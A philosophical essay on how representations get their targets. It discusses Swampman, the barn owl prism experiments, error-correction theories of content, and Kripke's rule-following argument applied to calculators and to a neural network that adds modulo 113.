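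The structural version has the awkward consequence that randomly moving gas can mean something. Somewhere in the universe, gas particles may briefly form the pattern "1+1=2". Random motion is the better explanation of gas in general, but if we consider only that patch at that moment, the hypothesis that something arranged it to state a truth explains the pattern very well. Demski thinks, though he is not sure, that we need to be able to consider things individually, so he accepts this consequence of the structural version. He regards the two versions as a choice rather than a dilemma.

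A commenter tries to attribute thoughts to Swampman but not to the gas, because Swampman has mechanisms that produce states and others that use them, while the gas has neither. This is a sensible restriction, but the commenter admits that without history there may be several ways of identifying which mechanism uses the states. Millikan could appeal to selection to choose among them.

Whether structural optimisation belongs to the system or to its explainer depends partly on what the explainer has already chosen. Once the explainer has chosen an object, a set of rival hypotheses and a way of comparing them, no one gets to choose which hypothesis predicts best. Demski's fact is objective to that extent, like the patterns that Dennett thinks support an interpretation. But in the gas example, the answer changes when we look at a larger region, and nothing about the gas determines how large a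 region to consider.

Another problem is that accuracy depends on interpretation. The pattern in the gas looks accurate only if we read it as ordinary arithmetic, and we have to decide what Swampman's states are about before we can say how well they fit the world. His apparent memory of buying his house is false if it is about his own past, because he did not exist at the time, but true if it is about Davidson's. The hypothesis that something optimised his memories for accuracy favours reading them as about Davidson's past, since that makes more of them true, but Swampman would insist that he was remembering his own. We could give his insistence more weight than the accuracy of his memories, but then accuracy alone would not determine what they are about.

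## Targets set by error correction in the barn owl

Swampman could look again, see the cow's horns and change his mind, even though he had no history. Some philosophers think this ability to catch one's own mistakes gives a system its targets. Young barn owls are a good test of the idea because biologists know a lot about how sight corrects their hearing, and can also make an owl "correct" hearing that was already accurate.

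### Owls raised with prisms

A barn owl can catch a mouse in the dark by listening for it. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right ear, and this delay is the owl's main cue to how far left or right the source is. The delay for each direction depends on the size and shape of the head, so the owl's brain has to adjust to its own head. Owls that are blind from birth still develop a roughly normal map of the delays, which suggests that the map is largely innate and that experience refines it.

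Barn owls refine their sense of where sounds come from largely by sight. In *Vision Guides the Adjustment of Auditory Localization in Young Barn Owls*, Knudsen and Knudsen (1985) raised owls with one ear plugged. When the plug came out, the owls misjudged where sounds came from. Young owls corrected these errors within a few weeks, but only if they could see.

In *Vision calibrates sound localization in developing barn owls* (1989), the same two researchers report what happened when sight itself was misleading. They fitted 12 owls with prisms that shifted everything the owls saw to the right by 11, 23 or 34 degrees. The owls wore them from the day their eyes opened, for up to seven months. Owls with the 11-degree and 23-degree prisms came to turn their heads to the right of a sound's source by about as much as the prisms shifted their sight. Those with the 34-degree prisms turned only about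 17 degrees to the right of the source, half the prisms' shift. The researchers concluded that sight can shift hearing by about 20 degrees at most.

The change makes sense given what the owl sees. An owl can barely move its eyes, so it has to turn its head to look at something. Suppose a mouse squeaks straight ahead of an owl wearing 23-degree prisms. The mouse appears 23 degrees to the right, so the owl has to turn that far away from the mouse's actual position to see it in the centre of its view.

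The adjustment takes weeks and depends on age. Trivedi (2002) reports in National Geographic that young owls adapted fully to 23-degree prisms within two months, while adults had adapted only about 10 per cent as much after four months. When the researchers increased the shift gradually, from 6 to 11 to 17 degrees, adults adjusted slightly more than half as much as the young owls.

The researchers traced the change to the owl's midbrain. Most cells in the optic tectum respond both to things seen in a certain direction and to sounds from that direction. After eight weeks with prisms that shift sight to the right, a cell that used to respond to sounds from straight ahead responds to sounds from the left, where an object has to be to appear straight ahead through the prisms. In six owls that began wearing 23-degree prisms at about two months old, the delay between the ears that cells responded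 to most strongly shifted by an average of 43 millionths of a second. A shift of 50 millionths corresponds to roughly 20 degrees. New connections grow at an earlier stage of the pathway, where the old ones survive but inhibition suppresses their effect.

When the prisms came off, the owls at once turned directly towards things they saw, but their hearing took longer to recover. Discover's *bird brains* describes three owls that began wearing 23-degree prisms at ten days old. Knudsen removed the prisms after 220 days, and the owls' responses returned to normal in six months. According to *Brain Development, V*, a short summary of this research, the period in which owls can adapt to prisms ends between 70 and 200 days of age and lasts longest in owls that can fly freely in an aviary. These owls can recover normal hearing at any age.

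Not every animal makes corrections like these. In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry surgically rotated the eyes of newts and frogs by 180 degrees. A frog would then strike downwards at a lure above it, and it never learned to aim correctly.

The owl learns more than the frog, but the frog's error is easier to specify. Proposals about what a toad's state represents differ on what kind of thing is nearby, but they all give the same location. If the same is true of the frog, then the frog is wrong about direction on every proposal. It seems to be making a mistake even though it cannot correct it and may not be able to register it. This is a difficulty for the view that a system can make only errors it can detect.

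### Errors that a system can detect

Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, holds that a theory of representation must explain system-detectable error, meaning error that the representing system itself can register. Without it, he argues, mistakes could not guide what a system does or learns. He thinks that causal and historical theories explain error only from an outside observer's point of view. A frog cannot compare the evolutionary history of its fly-representations with its current response to a pebble, so on a historical theory it could never find out that the response was wrong.

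He also gives a counterexample to Fodor's one-way dependence condition. A poison molecule mimics one of the body's chemical signals and sets off the same activity in a cell. The poison can do this only because the real signal can, but the real signal's effect does not depend on the poison's. This meets Fodor's condition, but the cell does not seem to misrepresent anything.

Gładziejewski explains the regress behind Bickhard's complaint in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*. If representing something consists in corresponding to it, then to check a representation, a system would need a second representation of whether the first corresponds to the world, a third to check the second, and so on.

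The standard this argument sets for historical theories seems too high. A person can taste that milk is sour without knowing what chemical change made it sour. Similarly, a frog might register from the feel of a pebble that something had gone wrong, even if a fact about the frog's ancestors made it wrong. Bickhard is right that the frog cannot consult its history, but it might detect something that reliably accompanies the error.

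Bickhard's own theory tries to build error detection out of parts that do not already represent anything. A frog that sees a fly can flick its tongue, but if it also sees a hawk's shadow, it may do better to jump into the water. Bickhard proposes that some internal states point to the available actions, much as a computer program can store the address of a subroutine. Other pointers link each action to the internal state it should lead to. If the frog flicks its tongue and does not enter the expected state, the mismatch is a fact about the frog's internal states, and it can affect what the frog does next.

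The expected outcome has to be an internal state, because an expectation about the outside world would already be a representation. The expectation still has content about the surroundings, because an action leads to the expected state only in suitable ones. When the frog indicates that a tongue-flick will have a certain result, it implicitly represents its surroundings as the kind that will produce that result. If the surroundings are not of that kind, the frog has misrepresented them, and the failed action can reveal the error.

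Gładziejewski thinks that guiding action is too weak a condition, because some structures guide action without doing anything recognisably like representing. He would also require the representation to correspond in some way to what it represents. In the owl, however, one natural form of correspondence, a match in order and spacing, would not help to identify the error, because a map of directions that has shifted evenly by 23 degrees keeps both. The Autobot's card similarly keeps its structure when someone puts it in upside down.

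In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski start from actions that fail even though the agent is rational. For example, Alice waits at a stop for the 9:05 bus, unaware that the service ended the day before. Her waiting makes sense if she falsely believes the bus is coming, but otherwise she seems irrational. They argue that learning from mistakes also requires representation, even when the learner is unaware of the process.

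But they do not think that every mechanism that reduces a discrepancy represents something. A Watt governor slows a steam engine when it runs too fast, but the governor cannot allow for error in its own measurement. A more advanced controller could compare two independent indicators of the engine's speed and so keep track of their accuracy. Their earlier chapter, *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, describes this kind of coherence checking as purely computational. A system can detect that two of its states conflict without already having access to what either state means. They also hold that representational mechanisms have biological functions, so their account does not need the check to set the target by itself.

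Correction has a larger role in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022), which presents it as a way out of a dilemma for Dretske's view that learning fixes content. If a state must correlate perfectly with something during the learning period, its content is clear, but the animal cannot make mistakes while it learns, though real animals often do. If a weaker correlation is enough, mistakes are possible, but the state again has rival candidate contents, as with the toad.

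Buckner's solution is that a state represents whatever property it would be systematically likely to indicate better in the animal's environment if properly functioning error-correction learning revised it. For example, an animal that takes a plastic decoy for a duck will expect quacking and feathers. When they don't appear, it may give more weight to quacking and less to the features that decoys share with ducks. If further revisions would make its state a better indicator of ducks, the state already represents ducks, and the animal's response to the decoy was a mistake.

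Buckner argues that this is not circular and does not require the future to affect the present, because the animal only compares what it predicted with what it now perceives. It does not need to know where its learning will end. He also denies that every revision is correct just because the animal made it, since a bad one will lead to more failed predictions.

Researchers can test the theory's consequences. Buckner and two colleagues trained ravens to look through a peephole and steal food they had watched an experimenter hide. The ravens later hid their own food while a recording of another raven played next door. When the peephole was open, they guarded their food as they did when another bird was watching, although no other bird was in sight. Buckner takes this as evidence that the ravens represented whether another bird could see, not just where its eyes were pointing. An animal that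 represented only another's gaze direction would have had no gaze to respond to.

These accounts improve on historical ones because the standard affects how the system behaves now. A toad's ancestors help explain why it has prey-detecting cells, but they cannot change how it responds to the next piece of cardboard, whereas a failed prediction can. These accounts also handle Swampman more easily, because he could begin to detect his mistakes as soon as he started acting. However, whatever causes the correction does not necessarily set the target.

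### Whether the adapted owl is wrong

The verdicts below come from applying these theories to the owl as an illustration, and the theories' defenders have not given them. The example is an owl wearing 23-degree prisms, and we assume for now that each cell in its auditory map keeps the content it had before. There are at least two candidates for what the map is supposed to get right.

| Stage | If the target is the sound's direction | If the target is agreement with sight |
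|---|---|---|
| Before the prisms | correct | correct |
| First day with prisms | correct | error |
| After adapting | error | correct |
| First day without prisms | error | error |

If the target is the direction of the sound, the owl has acquired an error that it cannot detect by comparing its hearing with its sight, because the two now agree. If the target is agreement with sight, the adapted owl has no error, but it was wrong on the first day, even though it located sounds accurately then. Knudsen and Knudsen found that sight corrects hearing whether or not sight is accurate, so the correcting process gives us no reason to prefer the direction of the sound as the target.

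Bickhard's theory seems to favour the adapted owl. When the owl hears a mouse and turns its head, the mouse appears in the centre of its view. If the owl anticipated this, its action has succeeded. On the first day with prisms, the same kind of action failed, which showed that at least one of the owl's assumptions was false, but not which one. The owl was right about where the sound came from and wrong to rely on its eyes, yet it was its hearing that changed.

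Evidence also suggests that the owl corrects its auditory map mainly by comparing it with the visual map place by place, rather than by registering whether each head turn brings the source of a sound to the centre of gaze. Knudsen's laboratory considered both possibilities and gave owls different optical conditions in the centre of their view and at the edges. If centring had been the standard, the whole auditory map should have shifted to suit the conditions at the centre. Instead, each part shifted to suit the conditions in its own region.

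This result fits coherence checking better than it fits anticipated outcomes. Action may still matter, since Knudsen suggested that the visual signal might reach the auditory map only under certain conditions, perhaps when the owl is paying attention. But if the main standard is a match between maps, the owl's case is only limited evidence that content comes from what an animal expects its actions to achieve.

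Bielecka and Miłkowski could say that the adapted owl is wrong because the biological function of its auditory map is to locate sounds. That would give the expected verdict, but the function would then set the target, and the coherence check would only be a means of reaching it. The function may also be too imprecise to set a single target. Ancestral owls did not wear prisms, so bringing hearing into line with sight usually made hearing more accurate. Selection could have favoured the process for both effects, which leaves the same kind of tie as in the toad case.

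Buckner might not assign his kind of content to a map in the midbrain, because he is mainly concerned with flexible learning by whole animals. If we extend his definition to the owl, what the auditory cells represent depends on what we count as the owl's environment. Learning makes the cells better indicators of where a sound's source will appear to be if the environment includes the prisms, and of where the source is if the environment is the owl's normal habitat. Buckner's requirement that learning function properly does not rule out either answer, because the learning mechanism works properly in an owl that adapts to prisms.

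Buckner also says that, on his theory, content depends on the likeliest stable future. If so, what the owl represents could depend on whether the experimenter intends to remove the prisms, which seems irrelevant to what it hears now. The 34-degree prisms raise a further problem because learning with them stops about halfway between the two candidate targets. It would be strange to say that the owl's target was a direction 17 degrees away from the sound. Buckner could say that content depends on what learning was approaching, not on where it stopped, but he would then need a way to identify a target that learning never reached.

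### Why an error signal needs a target

These difficulties are instances of a general objection. An error signal compares two states of the system, such as one from the ears and one from the eyes. A mismatch does not determine which state is wrong, or what either is about. The signal can also mislead, as it does when an owl wears prisms, but only if there is something it was supposed to register. It therefore needs a target of its own. Adding another signal to check the first would raise the same question about the second signal, and a similar regress threatens attempts to say which rule a person is following.

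Songbirds provide a simpler example. Gong et al. (2026) model how a young male zebra finch memorises an adult tutor's song. In the model, changes in the brain circuits for hearing produce an internal error signal, which the finch can later use to practise on its own. If a finch memorised the song wrongly, practice would bring its singing closer to the wrong song and the error signal would weaken. Comparing its song with its memory would not reveal the mistake, which exists only if the memory was supposed to match the tutor's song.

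A defender of error correction can reply that further action would expose a false agreement, because an owl has to catch mice as well as compare sights with sounds. In films on the website Auditory Neuroscience, an owl that has recently started wearing prisms aims to the right of a mouse and misses. After several attempts, it catches one with the prisms still on. Later, after its hearing has adapted, it catches a mouse in complete darkness.

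The early misses did expose a problem with the owl's sight, and the owl changed its aim. But its later success in the dark counts against the reply. It probably succeeds because it hears the mouse too far to the right but strikes to the left of where it hears it, so the two changes cancel out. If so, the shift in its hearing helps it to hunt. While the prisms stay on, both its head turns and its strikes succeed, so neither gives it a reason to change its hearing back.

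Millikan holds that a state's content depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Someone who shares this view could even deny that the adapted owl is wrong. A cell that used to mean "straight ahead" may now mean "23 degrees to the left", since the owl has learned to strike there when the cell fires. The table above would then have the wrong entry for the adapted owl. This interpretation seems reasonable for an owl that has worn prisms for months, but it is hard to say on which day the cell's content changed.

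Removing the prisms exposes the mismatch. But if we appeal to everything an owl might discover in other circumstances, we have to decide which circumstances count. Stronger prisms or a plugged ear, for example, would shift its hearing in other directions. We could count only normal circumstances, but Hundertmark's argument about dispositions suggests that these are difficult to define without appealing to history again.

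Another reply is that several senses can converge on an object. If an owl sees, hears and touches a mouse in the same place, the best explanation is that a mouse is there, and it would be strange to say that each sense was only about what the others registered. This reply is good when the senses are independent, but in the adapted owl, hearing agrees with sight because sight has recalibrated it. If someone sets one clock by another, their later agreement is no evidence that either is right. Bielecka and Miłkowski's controller needs independent indicators for the same reason, and correcting hearing by sight makes the owl's two indicators less independent.

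In the earplug experiment, the owls misjudged where sounds came from when the plug came out, and sight corrected their hearing. In the other experiment, the same kind of process made their hearing inaccurate. If we say that the process succeeded in the first case and failed in the second, we are judging it by where the sound really came from, and we still have to explain why that is the right test.

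### Giving the object the last word

The philosophers John Haugeland and Brian Cantwell Smith proposed a more demanding answer, in which a thinker must treat the object itself as settling whether she is right about it. In his 1998 essay "Truth and Rule-Following", Haugeland argued that thinking about objects requires a commitment to standards for what those objects can be like. The thinker also needs ways of finding out about the objects that could produce results the standards rule out, and she must refuse to tolerate such conflicts when they arise.

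Chess, which Haugeland often used as an example, illustrates the idea. Suppose a player notices that a bishop that began on a white square is now on a black one. A bishop can move only along squares of one colour, so she looks again and then asks whether somebody knocked the board, rather than just recording a surprising fact about bishops. If this kept happening however carefully she checked, she would have to consider whether the game was chess at all.

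Smith developed a related view in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguished judgment from reckoning, the kind of calculation he thought computers excelled at. A system capable of judgment holds its representations accountable to the world, and it matters to the system whether they are right. It must distinguish how things are from how it represents them, and be prepared to give up the representation.

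The owl lets its sight overrule its hearing and does not seem to check whether its sight is right. A person wearing the same prisms might remember them and conclude that both her eyes and her ears were misleading her, even if the two came to agree. She could then measure the direction of the sound with instruments, and she would stop trusting those too if she found that they were faulty. Since she is prepared to reject any particular check, it is implausible that her target is just agreement with one of them.

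This answers the objection better than adding more signals does, and it partly reconciles the idea that a system's own standards set its targets with the idea that something outside the system must set them. The person's commitment is part of her own standard, but it makes her answerable to something that none of her checks can guarantee. But if only thinkers with this commitment have targets, then neither the owl nor Sperry's frog is ever wrong about where anything is. Haugeland was willing to deny that other animals have thoughts about objects in his sense, though most biologists would want to say that the frog misjudges the direction of the lure.

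The proposal also cannot explain how the first thoughts got their targets. To treat a mouse's actual location as the test of whether one is right about where it is, one must apparently already be able to think about the mouse. This is a bigger problem for Bickhard, who wants to show how representation arises from processes that do not represent. Haugeland and Smith were describing what answerability to objects involves, not trying to explain it in terms of something more basic.

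Some targets may remain unsettled even for a thinker who has this commitment. When the walker checks the animal behind the hedge, she lets that animal determine whether it has horns, which helps explain why her belief is about the animal and not about her own visual impressions. But if the animal were one of Dennett's schmorses, she would face the same choice about "horse" that his tribe faced about "glug".

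## Whether a calculator's behaviour settles which rule it follows

Nothing that Dennett's tribe had said or done settled whether "glug" meant methane or any gaseous hydrocarbon. In his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, the philosopher Saul Kripke set out an argument that the same is true of every word, even "plus". He drew it from his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and did not present it as his own view. The argument is the best available support for the claim that any standard a system has fits more than one target. The example of the walker and her checks was too narrow to prove that claim.

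### Sixty-eight plus fifty-seven

Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now works out 68 + 57 for the first time. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant another function, which Kripke calls "quus" and writes as ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that he doubts only whether 125 is the answer that fits what a speaker meant by "plus". He admits that it is wild to suggest she meant something other than addition, but if the suggestion is false, some fact about her must make it false. He also allows her a perfect memory of everything she has ever said and thought, because he is asking what makes it true that she meant addition, not how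 she knows it.

Her past answers can't be that fact, because they fit both functions equally well. She might say that she was following a more basic rule for adding two numbers, which was to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives the usual result unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, and then gives 5. The sceptic can say the same about any rule she offers for interpreting "count", and about her intention to add, because an intention needs content just as a word does.

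The argument is a hard test for the view that a system's own standards set its targets. Suppose a calculator checks each answer by taking the two numbers in the opposite order and signals an error if the results differ. Given 57 and 68, a machine that adds would pass because it gives 125 in either order, and a machine that computes quus would pass because it gives 5 in either order. A more demanding check would help only if something already settled which rule the check follows.

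She might next appeal to what she would have said. If anyone had asked her for 68 + 57 last week, she would have answered 125, which counts against quus. But her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so everything she is disposed to say also fits "skaddition", a function that gives the sum of numbers she could add in her lifetime and 5 for all others.

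She may also be disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she regularly answers 10 for 6 + 5, 11 for 6 + 6 and 12 for 6 + 7. If her dispositions determine what she means, these answers are correct and she means something other than addition, just as the causal theory made the walker right about the cow. Kripke's main objection is that her dispositions are facts about what she will say, whereas what she means by "plus" is supposed to determine what she ought to say.

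Defenders of dispositions usually appeal to ideal conditions, in which a person would have enough time and memory to add any two numbers. Kripke replies that nobody knows what she would do if her brain were stuffed with the extra matter this would take. She might go mad, or start answering 5. We could specify that she would still carry out her intentions, but then we would be assuming that she intends to add rather than do something else.

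### When a machine breaks down

Kripke challenges the idea that a calculator is in a better position than a person because engineers have built its rule into it. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs his argument from a long footnote in the book and the transcript of a 1984 lecture in which Kripke spoke for himself. Kripke was criticising functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its role in a larger system. On one version, the brain runs a program, and to multiply in one's head is to run a certain routine. Kripke asks what makes it a routine for multiplying.

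The routine can't give the product of any two numbers, because real machines have limited storage. A machine with a fixed memory can add numbers of any length if it receives them one column at a time, since it only has to remember what to carry, but it cannot multiply numbers of any length. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited storage, can multiply them. But Kripke points out that a Turing machine is an abstract program, and that any physical device running it will occasionally malfunction and eventually break down.

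Burgess gives a counterpart of quus for multiplication. "Nultiplication" gives the product of two numbers if both are below N and 0 otherwise, where N is a power of 10 greater than the number of particles in the visible universe. No calculator will ever give an answer that distinguishes multiplication from nultiplication. With a smaller N, the two can give different answers in ordinary use. Suppose a cheap calculator shows 0 whenever either number has more than four digits. Its owner will call this a limitation, but it is what a device for nultiplying should do if N is 10,000.

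Kripke argues that malfunctioning is not a physical property, because a thing malfunctions only if it fails to do what it is supposed to do. This is his answer to the obvious reply that the calculator would give the product if nothing went wrong, and Burgess considers it the most important point in the discussion. Suppose a worn gear slips, and an old adding machine shows 124 for 68 + 57. A physical description of the slip doesn't determine whether it was a fault, because the machine has malfunctioned if we treat it as an adder but has worked perfectly if we treat it as a device for a function whose value here is 124.

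We rarely notice this because the designers' intentions normally settle which function a machine is supposed to compute. Kripke asks us to imagine a machine that fell from the sky. Like the chess program that arose from copying errors, it would have no designer whose intentions could settle which function it is supposed to compute. The same is true of a brain, unless somebody designed it.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, thinks the usual account of what it takes for a physical system to compute a function needs only a minor addition to escape these criticisms without circularity. This is plausible for some machines. If an adding machine consists of identical units, one for each column of digits, we can work out from its mechanism what it would do with another unit, without knowing what the machine is for. This helps with the problem that the machine is finite, but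 it does not tell us whether a unit with a worn gear is a broken adding unit or a sound unit of another kind.

Burgess mentions that there are different ways of matching one physical machine to one program, but sets them aside for simplicity. They pose a further difficulty, even for a machine that never fails and has no untested cases.

### A network that fits 112 labellings

The example comes from Nanda and colleagues (2023), who studied a small neural network that had learned to add modulo 113. Here the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 70 is 17. The network receives two tokens, which are arbitrary symbols, and produces a third. Let us assume it gives the right token for all 12,769 pairs (113 × 113). Then no cases remain on which a function like quus could differ from addition.

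We would normally say that token 3 stands for the number 3. But we could choose any whole number k from 1 to 112 and let each token x stand for kx modulo 113. The table shows the case where k is 2, so every token stands for twice its usual number, modulo 113.

| Tokens in and out | Sum with the usual labels | Sum with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 give 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| 60 and 70 give 17 | 60 + 70 = 17 | 7 + 27 = 34 |

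The network does the same thing in both columns, and every sum is correct because k(a + b) = ka + kb, which holds modulo 113 as well as in ordinary arithmetic. Since 113 is prime, no two tokens receive the same number. The choice of k starts at 1 because if k were 0, every token would stand for 0.

There are exactly 112 labellings on which the network always adds correctly and different tokens stand for different numbers. Choosing what token 1 stands for fixes the rest, because the network produces token 2 from 1 and 1, token 3 from 2 and 1, and so on. Many more labellings are possible if the network doesn't have to be adding. For example, if each token stands for the next number up, then tokens 3 and 5 stand for 4 and 6, and the output, token 8, stands for 9, so the network is adding two numbers and subtracting 1.

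Looking inside the network does not settle which rule it follows. Whatever activity token 3 produces represents 3 on one labelling and 6 on another, while the causal links between patterns of activity are the same on both. The error signal used in training does not settle it either. Given tokens 3 and 5, it penalised every output except token 8. With the usual labels, it was correcting wrong answers to 3 + 5, and with k = 2, it was correcting wrong answers to 6 + 10. Relabelling changes what the network's behaviour and its standard are about in the same way, so both are always about the same numbers. This is an exact version of Millikan's objection that isomorphism alone does not determine content.

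Facts outside the network could settle which rule it follows. Its builders numbered the tokens and meant token 3 to stand for 3, and their intention settles the matter as a vending machine's owner settles which coin it detects. The network's connections to other things might also settle it. Suppose one device supplies token 3 whenever there are three marbles on a tray, and another puts out eight marbles whenever the network produces token 8. It is then natural to say the tokens stand for numbers of marbles. Someone could still insist that token 3 stands for six half-marbles, so we would also need a reason to count in whole marbles.

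People are not isolated as this network is. A child learns "three" partly by counting things, so the example does not show that nobody means 3 by "three". It does show that a system can have a consistent standard, and meet it every time, without the standard determining what the system's states are about.

### Selected functions and natural properties

Millikan replied to Kripke in a 1990 paper, using the hoverfly's pursuit of females as her example. Suppose no ancestral male ever had to turn through one particular angle. A rule that makes an exception for that angle fits everything those males did, but the exception did nothing to help them, so it is not part of what the mechanism was selected to do. A similar argument works for learned skills. People may have kept using the usual routine for adding because it helped them share food and settle debts, and the clause in quus about numbers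 from 57 upwards played no part in that.

This is more convincing than the appeal to selection in the toad's case, because every remaining candidate there had contributed to the toads' survival, whereas quus contains a clause that never had any effect. The sceptic can still say that past calculations succeeded because they gave the right value of quus, which is true, since the two functions had the same values in those cases. To exclude this explanation, Millikan needs the principle that a good explanation leaves out idle exceptions. The principle is reasonable, but it does not come from natural selection. It also does not help with the network, because none of the 112 labellings contains an idle exception.

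David Lewis's interpreter prefers natural properties to contrived ones, so Lewis can explain why quus is a bad candidate without appealing to history. He held that some distinctions are part of the world, whatever anyone thinks or cares about. On this view, if addition and quus fit someone's use of "plus" equally well, she means addition because it is the more natural function. Kripke had already objected to a similar appeal to simplicity, arguing that nobody had worked out the right measure of simplicity and that the sceptic could reinterpret any human measure. Burgess points out that Lewis's distinctions are not human measures, so this objection does not apply to them.

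Burgess compares the idea to cutting a diamond. The cutter's taps are weak and touch only part of the surface, but the crystal splits along one of its own planes, and that plane then determines whether further taps are in the right place. He admits he can respond to the idea only with an incredulous stare, but it explains how a limited number of answers could settle an unlimited number of cases, which the other replies struggle to explain.

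Lewis's preference for naturalness helps less when the rivals are equally natural, as they seem to be for "glug". The rivals are more clearly equal in the network's case, because all 112 labellings use the same numbers and the same operation. Letting token 3 stand for 3 is no simpler than letting it stand for 6, because the name "3" itself comes from our labelling. If devices connect the network to marbles, however, naturalness might give us a reason to count whole marbles rather than halves.

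If Lewis is right, a calculating person has a determinate target. Her own standards narrow the candidates, and a fact about the world determines which one is the target. This target-fixing fact is objective even in the stronger sense, since it does not depend on any mind.

### Agreement with other people

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about a person determines what she means, but holds that we can still say people mean things. On his view, we need only ask when it is appropriate to say so. Suppose a customer gives a grocer a slip of paper marked "five red apples", and the grocer counts out five apples. We can say that both mean five by "five" because their uses agree, and this agreement makes shopping possible. If the customer began to give bizarre answers to simple sums, the grocer would lose his grounds for saying that she meant plus by "plus".

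On this view, a Robinson Crusoe who had been alone since birth would have nothing to check his answers against. Whatever seemed right to him would be right, so he could not be following a rule. If he lived in a community, other people could disagree with him.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that a community has the same problem. Its members can answer only a finite number of questions, so their answers fit both addition and skaddition, and whatever seems right to all of them will be right. He also thought that Crusoe could compare his answers with marks he had made earlier. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker likewise argued that following a rule requires a regular practice over time, but not more than one person.

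The network illustrates Blackburn's objection. If a thousand copies corrected one another's outputs, they would agree on every pair of tokens, and all 112 labellings would still fit them all. Their agreement would not determine which number a token stands for, although comparing outputs could expose a faulty copy. Kripke's Wittgenstein would reply that he never claimed agreement could determine this, because he was describing when we may say that someone means something, not looking for a fact that makes it true, but that reply concedes that the community does not supply the target either.

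### Meaning as a basic fact

Someone could also say that the woman simply means addition, and that no other fact about her makes this true. Kripke allows that this view may be irrefutable, but he calls it desperate. It would require a finite mind to be in a state that settles the right answer for every pair of numbers, and it doesn't explain how she knows, without inferring it, which state she is in.

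Neither objection is decisive, since any successful account of meaning must explain how a finite person can mean something that applies to endless cases. But the proposal gives us no way to tell which things have such states. Few people would say that the network just means 3 by token 3. If we credit the woman with a basic fact of this kind and the network with none, we will want to know why, and the proposal rules out any further explanation.

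### How recent theories fare

Papic (2025), in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, uses Kripke's argument to assess several current theories. She takes it to impose three requirements on a theory of content:

1. The theory must make a representation apply to the right things, so that "plus" stands for addition.
2. It must allow for a difference between correct and incorrect uses.
3. It must not explain a representation's content by appealing to other states that already have content.

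Philosophers disagree about how much the correctness requirement demands. Some think a word's meaning must give people a reason to use it in a certain way. Papic follows Boghossian's simpler reading, on which a word's meaning determines only which uses are correct. If "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things, whether or not anyone has a reason to speak correctly. She concludes that Kripke refuted the theories he examined but did not show that every possible theory must fail.

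The theories Papic examines still fail. On a simple causal theory, a word for a kind of thing gets its reference when someone names a sample. But the sample belongs to many kinds, so the philosopher Max Deutsch proposed that the word refers to the kind that was causally relevant to the naming. He compared this to a hot liquid cracking a glass beaker because of its heat and not its other properties. Papic replies that several properties can be causally relevant to the same event. This doesn't matter when we explain why a beaker broke, but on Deutsch's proposal a word has a determinate reference only if exactly one kind was causally relevant to the naming.

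She thinks teleosemantics would face another problem even if it solved those with indeterminacy. If a person's evolutionary past determines what her thoughts are about, their content may differ both from what she can tell by reflection and from what other people need to ascribe to her to make sense of her reasoning. This seems more serious for the woman adding numbers than for a toad, which does not reason about what it means.

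Papic also considers theories that derive content from what an experience is like. Kripke had argued that even if meaning addition had its own feeling, no one could work out from that feeling that they should answer 125. Papic adds that if "what an experience is like" includes how the world seems, it already includes content, and if it includes only a raw feeling, it is the wrong sort of thing to provide any. She also argues from a series of colours that change very gradually. A person may report that her experiences of any two neighbouring shades have the same content. If she is right, her experiences of the first and last shades also have the same content, although those shades look quite different. A theory that relies on introspection cannot easily say that her reports are mistaken.

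Papic denies that the failures count against physicalism in particular, because non-physical candidates fail too. Her standard is demanding because she wants a theory to give representations determinate contents. Bergman would reject that standard for toads' representations, but it is much harder to reject for "plus".

### Norms within a single organism

Rule-following arguments also threaten the idea that an organism can set norms for itself. Enactivists explain cognition through an organism's activity in maintaining itself, and many avoid talk of internal representations. In Ezequiel Di Paolo's version, an organism has a norm because it must keep producing itself to survive. Survival is all or nothing, so Di Paolo adds that many organisms can also register when they are nearing the limits of what they can survive, and act to move away from them. Sugar therefore has a value for a bacterium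 that feeds on it, and enactivists say that the bacterium follows its own norm when it swims towards more sugar.

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015), in *Enactivism, action and normativity*, compare the bacterium to one of Wittgenstein's pupils. The pupil adds 2 correctly below 1000, but when his teacher asks for 1000 + 2, he answers 1004. He insists that he is going on as before, because he took the rule to be to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000. His answer fits his understanding of the rule and does him no harm, yet it is wrong. Heras-Escribano and his co-authors conclude that if an organism's own responses set the norm, seeming right is no different from being right.

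This does not hold for the bacterium. If it swims away from the sugar, it may starve, whatever its internal regulation treats as success. Di Paolo's account therefore leaves room for failure, but it lacks a norm precise enough for arithmetic, since the pupil will survive equally well whether he says 1002 or 1004. Heras-Escribano and colleagues similarly argue that a skill's role in keeping someone alive does not explain what counts as exercising it correctly. The same problem arises for Bickhard if he derives the norms of representation from self-maintenance alone.

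They argue instead that norms are essentially social, though nobody has to supervise every use of a rule. A person can invent a card game, play it alone a couple of times and forget it, as long as other people could in principle have learned it and judged her moves. But she must be able to realise that what seems right to her may be wrong, and they think people acquire this awareness through training in shared practices. They say we cannot judge a creature that lacks this awareness by norms at all, and give the example of a two-year-old who uses swear words.

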